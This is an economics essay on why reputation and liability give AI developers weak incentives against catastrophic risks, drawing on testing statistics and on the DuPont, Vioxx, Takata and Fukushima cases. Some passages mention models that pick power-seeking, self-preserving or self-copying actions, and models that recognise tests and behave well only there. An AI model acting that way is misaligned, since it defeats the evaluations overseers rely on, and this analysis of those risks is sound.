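Customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, and the developer might not know which it is either. It can run a model many times before release and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

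To establish that failures occur less than once in a million runs, the developer needs three million clean runs. If each run is an hour-long agent task, a thousand copies working in parallel need 125 days. Someone, or more likely another AI system, also has to check every result. If the checker misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs doubles from 3/n to 6/n. With a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean a thousand failures a day.

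A clean run shows only that the model didn't fail that time. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, got more out of each test by estimating the probability that a given query would produce the bad behaviour. This probability is often small but not zero, even for a query that the model almost always refuses. The highest probability among the queries rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

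The main experiment used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions for making the substance. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes and four models, 72% were. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

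They also forecast how often a model told to play different roles, such as a medical or sales assistant, would choose actions that gained it power, kept it running or copied it elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may act differently when it has real tools.

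This improves on counting clean runs, but it has limits that matter for catastrophes. The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line would hold, since this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but they could not check. They also drew their test queries and their "real" queries from the same source. In deployment, though, attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, and people find new uses for models. A fault triggered only by the failure of a particular bank wouldn't show up as a small probability in ordinary queries, so there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

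Models that recognise tests weaken both methods. The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as outside them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300,000 of three million clean runs are then informative, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives a bound. More realistic tests help, as the 2026 comparison of conventional tests with simulated deployment found for GPT-5.2. But developers would have to simulate rare situations as convincingly as common ones, and they may not have thought of the situation that causes the catastrophe.

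Engineers in other industries often avoid running millions of tests by dividing a failure into steps and testing each one. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently no more than one time in ten, the combined risk is at most 1 in 1,000. Testing each safeguard takes about 30 clean runs, whereas testing the whole system would take about 3,000. The safeguards may not be independent if a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, because an input that misleads one may well mislead the other.

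This uncertainty affects how much a developer is willing to pay for a safeguard. A safeguard's value to the firm depends on Δp, the amount by which it reduces the yearly risk, and a developer can't observe a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Its safety team may be right that a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe, but it has to argue from theory and small experiments, while the team that wants to release the model can point to the revenue.

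### Do small failures give warning?

A defender of reputation can reply that smaller failures usually precede catastrophes. If carelessness also causes small failures, customers can judge a developer by those without waiting for a large one. Suppose that a careless developer has a 50% chance of a minor incident each year and a careful one has a 5% chance. The careless developer then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going ten years without an incident, and the careful one has about a 60% chance. A buyer who initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would be 99.8% sure that it was careful after ten years without an incident, instead of 50.2%.

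A safeguard against catastrophe can also pay for itself by preventing small failures. In the example of the $500 billion company, reputation made such a safeguard worth $135 million a year to the firm, too little to justify a cost of $1 billion. If the same safeguard also lowers the yearly chance of a minor incident from 50% to 5%, and each incident costs the firm $2 billion in lost business, it saves another $900 million a year. The total is then $1.035 billion, so the firm buys the safeguard mainly to avoid minor incidents, and the protection against catastrophe is a by-product.

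Reputational damage from small failures can help prevent large ones only if the two share causes and the firm responds by removing those causes. An agent that deletes files without permission may have the same defect as one that shuts down a payment network. A chatbot that invents legal cases probably doesn't share a defect with one that helps someone make a weapon, because the first lacks knowledge and the second needs it to be of help. A developer could therefore fix the first problem without reducing the risk of the second. Proposals to increase damages for small accidents that foreshadow large ones also depend on shared causes.

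Even when common failures and catastrophes have the same causes, it often costs a firm less to suppress a visible failure than to fix its cause. The firm might block the phrases that produced an embarrassing answer, or settle with the victim in exchange for silence. Training the model on reported failures teaches it to avoid only the failures that people notice. Customers then see fewer incidents and wrongly infer that a catastrophe has become less likely.

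Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a general version of this problem in 1991, in which an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties. If pay depends on the measured duties, employees spend less time on the others. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get better scores and less of whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with weaker incentives, or none, when an important duty is hard to measure. The same problem arises for an AI developer's safety engineers if customers punish visible mistakes severely but can't see the risk of a catastrophe. The more the company stands to lose from visible mistakes, the more of its engineers will work on preventing them, and the fewer will be left to work on the rare failure. The effect disappears if the same work prevents both, or if the company hires more engineers.

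Firms can also receive a warning and ignore it. Biais and colleagues cite the explosion at BP's Texas refinery in March 2005. An independent panel found that the company's executives and refining managers had not provided effective leadership on process safety. The chair of the US Chemical Safety Board said BP's global management had known about problems with maintenance, spending and infrastructure well before the explosion. Hindsight probably makes such warnings look clearer than they were, since nobody investigates refineries with the same problems that didn't explode. But the case shows that a large company with a valuable reputation can know about a danger and leave it in place.

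AI developers could create their own warnings by monitoring the highest probability of a bad behaviour among real queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This would show a developer how close its model was to a failure before one occurred. It could help a developer that wants to know, but it would have little effect on the developer's reputation, since customers would not see the figure unless the developer published it, and a developer with an alarming figure would have reason to withhold it.

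### Managers with short horizons

The calculations so far treat the firm as a single decision-maker that cares about its whole future, but the people who run it may expect to leave within a few years. This matters when a safeguard's costs come before its benefits, because managers may leave before the benefits arrive. It makes no difference when the costs and benefits arrive together, because a manager who skips the safeguard this year bears this year's risk. Trout lists the large upfront costs of safety research among the reasons AI developers may do too little of it, along with the benefits that spill over to competitors.

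Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion now and would reduce the annual risk of a catastrophe by 0.0009 for the next twenty years. In the same example, each year of protection is worth $135 million to the firm. At an interest rate of 10%, twenty years of protection are worth about $1.15 billion today, so the firm should pay for the programme. A chief executive who plans to leave after five years, and cares only about profits until then, would value the protection at only about $510 million and reject the programme.

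Share prices don't solve this problem, because investors, like customers, see the same quiet years from careful and careless developers. They can see that profits are $1 billion lower, but not that the programme is worth more than it cost. If they knew that, the share price would rise when the company announced the programme, and an executive who owned shares would benefit immediately.

A company can instead delay its executives' pay and cancel it after an accident, as in the contract of Biais and colleagues. If a safeguard lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.0009, an executive who could earn an extra $1 million a year by skipping it would need to lose about $1.1 billion after a catastrophe for the temptation to disappear. Hardly any hired executives have that much to lose. Some founders do, but most of their wealth is in the company's shares, so they also gain when the company saves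 money. A founder who owns 2% of the company bears 2% of both the safeguard's cost and the loss it prevents, and so makes the same choice as the company would.

Experience can also mislead managers. A manager who refuses to pay for the safeguard and leaves after five years has a 99.5% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Such managers nearly always seem right, and a company that promotes people for good results will tend to promote them over colleagues who spent the money. Besides overconfidence, Trout mentions availability bias. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

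Trout also points to the winner's curse: the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. If ten developers honestly estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, some estimates will be too low by chance. The developer with the lowest estimate sees the least reason to wait and is likely to release first.

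## What changes when the harm is discovered late or cannot be traced?

In the base example, the safeguard was worth $135 million a year to the developer because everyone learned at once who had caused the accident. Suppose instead that people trace the accident to the developer only half the time (d = 0.5) and take five years to do so. At a 15% discount rate, a dollar lost in five years counts as about 50 cents today, so k is also about 0.5. The safeguard is then worth about $34 million a year to the developer but still $4.5 billion to society, so reputation supplies less than 1% of the incentive the developer should have, down from 3%.

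For a delay of T years and a discount rate r, k is 1/(1 + r)ᵀ:

| Delay | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 33 years | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

This assumes that the firm will still be worth $500 billion when the truth comes out, but a growing firm will have more to lose by then. If its value grows by 10% a year, the five-year delay removes only about a fifth of the deterrent, and the $34 million becomes $54 million. If its value grows at its discount rate, the delay makes no difference. So a long-lived, growing company has good reason to fear a late discovery, though the people who make its decisions may have much less reason to.

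### Who discounts most

A manager who skips a safeguard normally gets the saving and bears the risk in the same year. When harm is discovered late, she still gets the saving now, but the consequences may come after she has left. A chief executive with a 15% chance of leaving each year has only a 44% chance of still being in the job after five years, so the $34 million counts as about $15 million to her. Deferred pay helps only if it is deferred for longer than the harm takes to discover.

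Investors who plan to sell soon ordinarily still care about a company's distant future, because it affects what the next buyer will pay. But the next buyer can't allow for a fault that nobody outside the company knows about, so an investor who sells before the fault is discovered gets the full price and the buyer takes the loss.

Firms that expect a rival to overtake them have even less to lose. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance each year of losing its whole market, it has about a one in three chance of still having a market to lose after five years, which cuts the $34 million to $11 million. This is a milder version of Klein and Leffler's last-period problem.

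### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. From 1951 to 2013, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Lawsuits later forced the company to hand over thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales (2026) used in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct what DuPont's executives knew when they decided to keep releasing PFOA.

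By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. It moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the people living nearby.

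In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled its PFOA production.

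An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaving out environmental damage. By that estimate, the incinerator would have prevented about $20 of harm for every dollar it cost.

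By 2017, DuPont had paid over $1 billion. This included a $107 million settlement in 2005 with people who drank the water, about $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring, $16.5 million to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and $670 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, these payments were worth about $100 million. The $670 million, paid 33 years after the 1984 meeting, accounts for only about $31 million of that.

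Burning the waste therefore paid only if the chance of getting caught was above 19% ($18.8 million/$100 million). Even if the executives had been certain of getting caught, delay alone would have reduced their incentive to about 27% of the harm.

Did they think the chance was below 19%? Nobody recorded a figure. Shapira and Zingales point to four lucky breaks for the victims:

- Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, usually defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
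- DuPont's managers and a company lawyer wrote frankly in emails that they didn't realise a court could obtain.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxin to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a study of 65,000 people.

Four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6% of the time, but that understates the chance of discovery because the truth could have come out in other ways. A 3M employee, for example, had already taken concerns about the chemical to the regulator. There is better evidence that companies commonly kept quiet in 1984. When the EPA offered chemical companies an amnesty in 1991 for risks they had failed to report, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen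 years combined.

The calculation also leaves out reputation. If DuPont had expected lost business to cost it as much as the legal payments, and at the same times, the break-even chance would have been about 9%.

DuPont and its successors have kept paying since 2017, as plaintiffs and governments have pursued them over PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that include PFOA. In 2025 they agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years, which DuPont (2025) estimated had a present value of about $500 million. In September 2026 they agreed to a $590 million settlement with North Carolina (National Law Review, *Tar Heel State Secures $590M from DuPont for PFAS*). At the same discount rate, $1 billion paid in 2026 was worth about $20 million in 1984. Another $3 billion of such payments would lower the break-even chance from 19% to about 12%, though some of this money concerns other chemicals and plants.

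Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior people at DuPont consciously chose to harm anyone, and the chief executive whom Bilott questioned seemed not to have known the worst. But they did find that the company habitually avoided learning about the harm. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

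### Why nothing stopped it

DuPont caused part of the delay that weakened the lawsuits. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo about PFOA's effects and had to return them for shredding.

Regulators relied on companies to report dangers. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA could demand tests only if it had evidence of a substantial risk. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. When it measured PFOA around the plant above its own safety limit of 1 part per billion, it raised the limit to 150.

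Reputation failed to deter DuPont partly because the facts spread slowly. The Tennants, the farming family who brought the first lawsuit after their cattle died, were shunned at church. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising. National reporters began covering the story once the court cases had produced documents they could safely quote, nearly twenty years after the 1984 meeting.

By then hardly anyone was left to punish. By 2003, 19 of the 29 people who sat on the board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives named in the documents and found only the former medical director, whose side had lost the argument. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, published a book on sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America's board.

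DuPont also distanced itself from the problem in 2015 by moving the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours, and it afterwards referred reporters' questions there. In June 2026 Chemours agreed to the first federal settlement with a PFAS manufacturer, which will cost it at least $450 million. The settlement leaves DuPont's liability for past violations open (Associated Press, *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties*, 2026). The EPA set the fine itself at $22.5 million after examining what Chemours could afford, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer*. DuPont's reputation was still good enough for it to merge with Dow Chemical in 2017.

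### Vioxx and Takata

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 its trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found that those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and kept selling Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion a year. It withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because another of its trials had found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo.

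Merck had less exclusive control of the evidence than DuPont. It published the first trial, although the journal's editors later complained that the article left out three heart attacks. Regulators added a warning to the label in 2002. But heart attacks are common, and no doctor could tell which of them Vioxx had caused. A study led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

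Merck lost 27% of its market value, about $27 billion, on the day of the withdrawal. Part of that loss reflected the end of sales of a profitable drug. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, or roughly $35,000 to $55,000 per extra case on Graham's estimate. By then its shares were trading above their price before the withdrawal.

Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, never recovered from a defect in its inflators. Their propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity until the inflator burst and sprayed metal into the car. The US Justice Department found that Takata had been giving carmakers false test data since about 2000. When an inflator burst in a Honda in 2004, Honda and Takata treated it as a freak event. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars. Recalls eventually covered around 100 million inflators worldwide, and the faulty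 ones killed more than two dozen people in the United States alone.

In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people. It filed for bankruptcy that June, a rival bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion, and shareholders lost nearly everything. But these losses came some 17 years after the false reports began. At a discount rate of 10% a year, losing a whole company in 17 years is equivalent to losing about a fifth of it today.

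### Does a firm that hides a failure pay more?

Someone who thinks reputation deters failures can reply that concealment makes the eventual punishment worse, so a sensible firm will own up early. The best evidence for this comes from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 American firms that federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value on the days when news of the misconduct broke. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, including $2.71 from lost reputation.

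Investors also punish firms sooner than courts do. Karpoff gives a median of 26 months from the start of a violation to its exposure, and another 41 months until enforcement ends. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day the first sign of trouble became public, so most of the punishment came before any verdict.

On these figures, a firm that discloses a problem loses $1 now, and a firm that hides it and gets caught loses $4.08 later. Hiding pays only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by k, is below about a quarter. With a 26-month lag and a 15% discount rate, k is 0.74, so the chance of exposure must be below about a third. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate that chance at 40% to 80%, by comparing enforcement cases with the number of firms that corrected their accounts. That would be enough to deter a rational fraudster, though only narrowly at the low end. The estimate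 is probably too high, because it leaves out firms that cheated and never corrected their accounts.

Pollution is a much easier crime to hide. If a polluter has a one in five chance of being exposed 20 years later, and discounts future losses at 10% a year, the penalty for hiding would have to be about 34 times the cost of owning up to deter it.

The three companies support this only in part. Takata gave carmakers false data for more than a decade and went bankrupt. Merck published its worrying trial, withdrew the drug itself and recovered within about three years. But DuPont hid far more than Merck did and seems to have suffered less. Its concealment did increase the damages it had to pay, since the emails helped plaintiffs win punitive damages, but the prospect of a large payout had not made it more open. DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue" and responded by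 writing less down.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that heavier penalties can encourage hiding. In the base example, the developer would spend up to $34 million a year to prevent an accident. Once an accident has happened, the developer stands to lose $150 billion if people trace it, or about $75 billion after discounting for the five-year delay. Cutting the chance of being traced from 50% to 10% would therefore be worth about $30 billion. A firm with a more valuable reputation will pay more to hide what it has done. The penalty for hiding also grows each year, so a firm that has kept quiet for ten years finds it harder to confess than it would have on the first day.

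### How this applies to AI

Some AI failures would be obvious within minutes. If an agent shut down a payment network, k would be close to 1 and the only doubt would be whose agent it was. Slower harms are more like those from Vioxx, a painkiller that was sold for five years before it was withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

Suppose 100 million people use an AI assistant for medical questions, and its advice raises their yearly chance of a serious medical error from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. The assistant would injure 100,000 extra people a year, but the chance that it caused any one victim's injury would be only one in eleven. Nobody could win a lawsuit on those odds, and no user would learn of the added risk from experience. Detecting it would take a controlled trial with roughly 160,000 people in each group, which an outside researcher could hardly afford. The developer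 could run the trial by giving two versions of the assistant to different users, as software companies routinely do, but it could also choose not to.

A developer that chooses not to look for problems doesn't have to lie about them, and its choice leaves little evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". The paper describes the same danger in AI companies that use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't observe them.

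Misuse is hardest to trace when the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published the numbers that make it work and anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer then has no record of what people ask. A criminal can strip out the safeguards, rename the model and combine it with others, and investigators may never learn where it came from. Even if they do, people may blame only the criminal. Kierans and colleagues point to a stricter rule for nuclear plants, whose operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They argue AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse. A court could impose that rule, but it couldn't make customers blame the developer.

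Several companies' systems can also contribute to the same loss. Suppose one company's agent wrongly approves a payment, a second company's monitoring model fails to flag it and a third company's agent sends the money. Any of the three could have prevented the loss, so each should take all of it into account. If the public divides the blame equally, each takes only a third into account, and the $34 million falls to about $11 million. It may fall further if the companies blame one another convincingly.

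In all these cases the developer probably holds the best evidence: records of what users asked and what the model did, the results of internal tests, and staff messages about them. Kierans and colleagues argue that keeping such evidence secret makes it hard to check a company's safety claims or to establish liability after harm. This secrecy puts outsiders in much the same position as the people who drank the water near Washington Works.

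Outsiders trying to trace harm from an AI model have some advantages over outsiders in the PFOA case. Anyone can question a public model and publish its answers, and thousands of researchers do, whereas nobody outside two companies was studying PFOA in 1984. An AI company's staff also write many messages, which can survive as evidence, as DuPont's did. But outsiders can no longer repeat a test once a developer retires the model, and developers decide how long to keep users' records. Deleting those records after a month protects users' privacy but also destroys evidence against the developer, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the aim.

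## What changes when the harm exceeds what the company is worth?

DuPont's executives could expect many years to pass before anyone traced the harm to them. Immediate discovery would still deter a company only up to what it is worth. A developer worth $500 billion that caused a $5 trillion catastrophe would lose only $500 billion, even if everyone knew within an hour that it was responsible and a court ordered it to pay in full the next day. Its shareholders wouldn't owe the rest, because company law limits their liability to what they invested.

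Someone who can't pay for all the harm they may cause is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects the care they take. He points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 exactly like one that leaves them owing $30,000.

### How much care a firm will pay for

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). After an accident the injurer pays for the harm, H, or hands over all its assets, y, whichever is smaller. It therefore chooses x to minimise

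x + p(x) × min(y, H)

Everyone together would want it to minimise

x + p(x) × H

The two differ only when y is less than H. A company's franchise value V is a better measure of y than its cash and buildings.

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on prevention has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each extra $1 billion of yearly spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The yearly risk is then p(x) = 1% × e^(−x), where x is yearly spending in billions of dollars. The developer keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar, which under this formula happens when its expected loss has fallen to $1 billion a year. The table shows what firms of different sizes spend if the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion.

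| Value of the firm | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk that remains | Expected harm to everyone, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or less | 0 | 1% | $50 billion |
| $500 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $2.6 billion | 0.07% | $3.6 billion |
| $5 trillion or more | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |

The last row shows the right amount of care. The $500 billion firm bears a tenth of the harm but spends about 40% of the right amount, because the first billions spent reduce the risk most. That leaves the risk ten times too high. A firm worth $100 billion or less spends nothing, because its expected loss is at most $1 billion even without any care. The formula is invented, and a different one would give different amounts, but in Shavell's model care always falls to zero when assets are low enough.

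The cap also affects whether a firm releases a dangerous product. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. In the example here, the model costs the $500 billion developer $2.6 billion a year in care and expected losses, so the developer will release any model that earns more than that. The full cost is $11.6 billion a year, but other people bear most of the $10 billion in expected harm.

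Shavell simplifies by treating care as effort instead of money. Trout reports the economist T. Randolph Beard's finding that when care costs money, victims in effect pay for part of it, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost that money to them anyway. The firm might even take too much care. This effect matters less the rarer the accident is. In the example, allowing for it changes the $500 billion firm's spending by only about $1 million a year.

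### Liability only for careless firms

The analysis so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, an extra dollar spent on care makes a payment slightly less likely, but under negligence, a firm that meets the required standard pays nothing.

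Under negligence, if the courts require the right amount of care, the $500 billion developer can spend $3.9 billion a year on care and never pay damages. Or it can spend $1.6 billion and accept a 0.2% chance each year of losing everything, an average loss of $1 billion a year. The second option is cheaper, so the firm takes too little care under both negligence and strict liability. Full care is cheaper only for firms worth more than about $1.84 trillion. A firm of that size would take full care under negligence but spend only $2.9 billion under strict liability.

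A negligence rule requires courts to know how much care was due and whether the firm took it, but AI developers keep much of the relevant evidence private. If a firm expects a court to overlook its carelessness half the time, the threshold doubles to about $3.7 trillion. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds the opposite ranking, with strict liability leading to more care than negligence, when care costs money, as most safety work at an AI developer does. A careful firm pays nothing under negligence, so it has no reason to count the harm its care doesn't prevent when it decides whether to release a model.

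### Reputation and liability draw on the same value

In the example at the end of the second section, the fear of losing customers gave a developer 3% of the incentive it ought to have. For small accidents, liability adds to that incentive. But lost customers and lawsuits both reduce V, and once either has reduced it to zero, the other adds no further incentive.

If the developer owes damages L, and distrust would cost it a fraction f of its value, its loss is

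min(V, L + f × V)

The table applies this to a firm worth $500 billion that would lose 30% of its value through distrust, assuming courts award damages equal to the harm.

| Harm | Paid in damages | Further loss from a ruined name | Total loss to the firm | Total as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | $250 billion | 250% |
| $350 billion | $350 billion | $150 billion | $500 billion | 143% |
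| $1 trillion | $500 billion | 0 | $500 billion | 50% |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | 0 | $500 billion | 10% |

Once the harm exceeds $350 billion, the firm has nothing more to lose. For the $5 trillion catastrophe, reputation alone would provide 3% of the right incentive and liability alone 10%, but both together would still provide only 10%.

Reputation still adds to deterrence when courts might not hold the developer liable. If the developer had only an even chance of being held liable for the $5 trillion, it would lose its entire $500 billion value if held liable and $150 billion from reputational damage if not. Its expected loss would be $325 billion, of which reputation accounts for $75 billion.

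If customers leave before the victims are paid, the company's value falls from $500 billion to $350 billion, and so does the amount the victims can collect. Shareholders lose everything whether or not customers leave, so the departures don't strengthen the deterrent.

Fines also come out of V, which can make regulators reluctant to impose them. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that this happens with oil, gas and coal firms whose clean-up bills have grown very large. Strict enforcement would bankrupt such a firm and leave the state with the clean-up, so regulators hold back, and the firm keeps its worn-out wells and mines running instead of closing them. The PFAS fine that the EPA set according to what Chemours could pay is a milder example.

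Some penalties fall outside V. A manager can go to prison or be ashamed for life whatever the company is worth.

### Do firms really take less care?

The model predicts that hazardous work will end up with firms that have little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in American industry between 1967 and 1980, when courts were making it easier for injured workers and consumers to sue. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company has good reason to move work with such hazards into a small firm, which may have closed by the time the large damages come due. They used regressions to examine the rate at which small firms entered different industries. Their later chapter of the same name links the change in liability rules to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into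 risky sectors.

This is suggestive, but small firms might have entered those sectors for ordinary commercial reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, so liability does deter polluters in general. The effect varied with firm size, and small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes. But the number of small firms hadn't necessarily grown, as it should have if large companies were moving dangerous work to them on a large scale.

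A better test would change how much a firm can lose without changing its business. Texas came close in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's records to compare small drillers, which could previously escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, with large ones, which mostly couldn't. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the rule took effect, while large drillers' violations hardly changed.

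Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since the rule should affect only firms that had been judgment-proof. Part of the improvement came from small drillers producing less, and those with the worst environmental records left the business. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Boomhower also found a decline in high-cost production, whose social cost may have exceeded its benefit. These drillers resemble the $500 billion developer that releases a model because others bear most of the harm.

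The problem persists across the industry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of well sales between 1992 and 2023. Companies often sell wells that are ageing and earning less, and the least valuable wells are especially likely to go to the least valuable firms. After a sale, wells produce about as much as others, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Using the states' own figures, Capital & Main, an American news organisation, estimates that plugging and cleaning up the wells would cost $151.3 billion if the job fell to government.

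Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. American law can make a parent company pay to clean up a toxic site that belonged to an insolvent subsidiary. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had run the polluting facility directly. The ruling gave new protection to parents in regions with broad rules, but not to those in regions where courts already applied a narrow rule.

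Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They also compared plants belonging to the same parent. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. The increase came from less prevention rather than more production. The plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes, while output and employment did not change detectably.

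The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the protection should matter most under the model, and among parents that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, since shares in the parents most exposed to it rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

This study is probably the strongest evidence that capping a firm's losses makes it less careful, but the 5% to 9% increase in pollution is modest. Regulators could still fine these plants, and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups. The study also covers routine pollution, which executives can notice far more easily than a small rise in the risk of a catastrophe.

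### Three companies that couldn't pay

When a company goes bankrupt, there can be little left to pay for the harm it caused. The US government recovered a fraction of its clean-up claims against three bankrupt companies listed by Akey and Appel: $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion, or roughly $40 billion, on the day of the earthquake and lost more than 90% of their value within three months. By 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors at ¥23.4 trillion, about seven times TEPCO's market value on the day of the earthquake.

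Japanese law gave TEPCO a strong reason to be careful, because a nuclear operator's liability is strict and unlimited. But TEPCO had to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security for the plant. In 2012 the government took a majority stake in the company for ¥1 trillion, and a state-backed body has advanced the money for compensation. TEPCO and other nuclear utilities are repaying that money over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they could afford, and an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

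Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern California. In November 2018 one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The day before the fire, the company was worth about $25 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, after saying that its liabilities for the 2017 and 2018 fires could exceed $30 billion.

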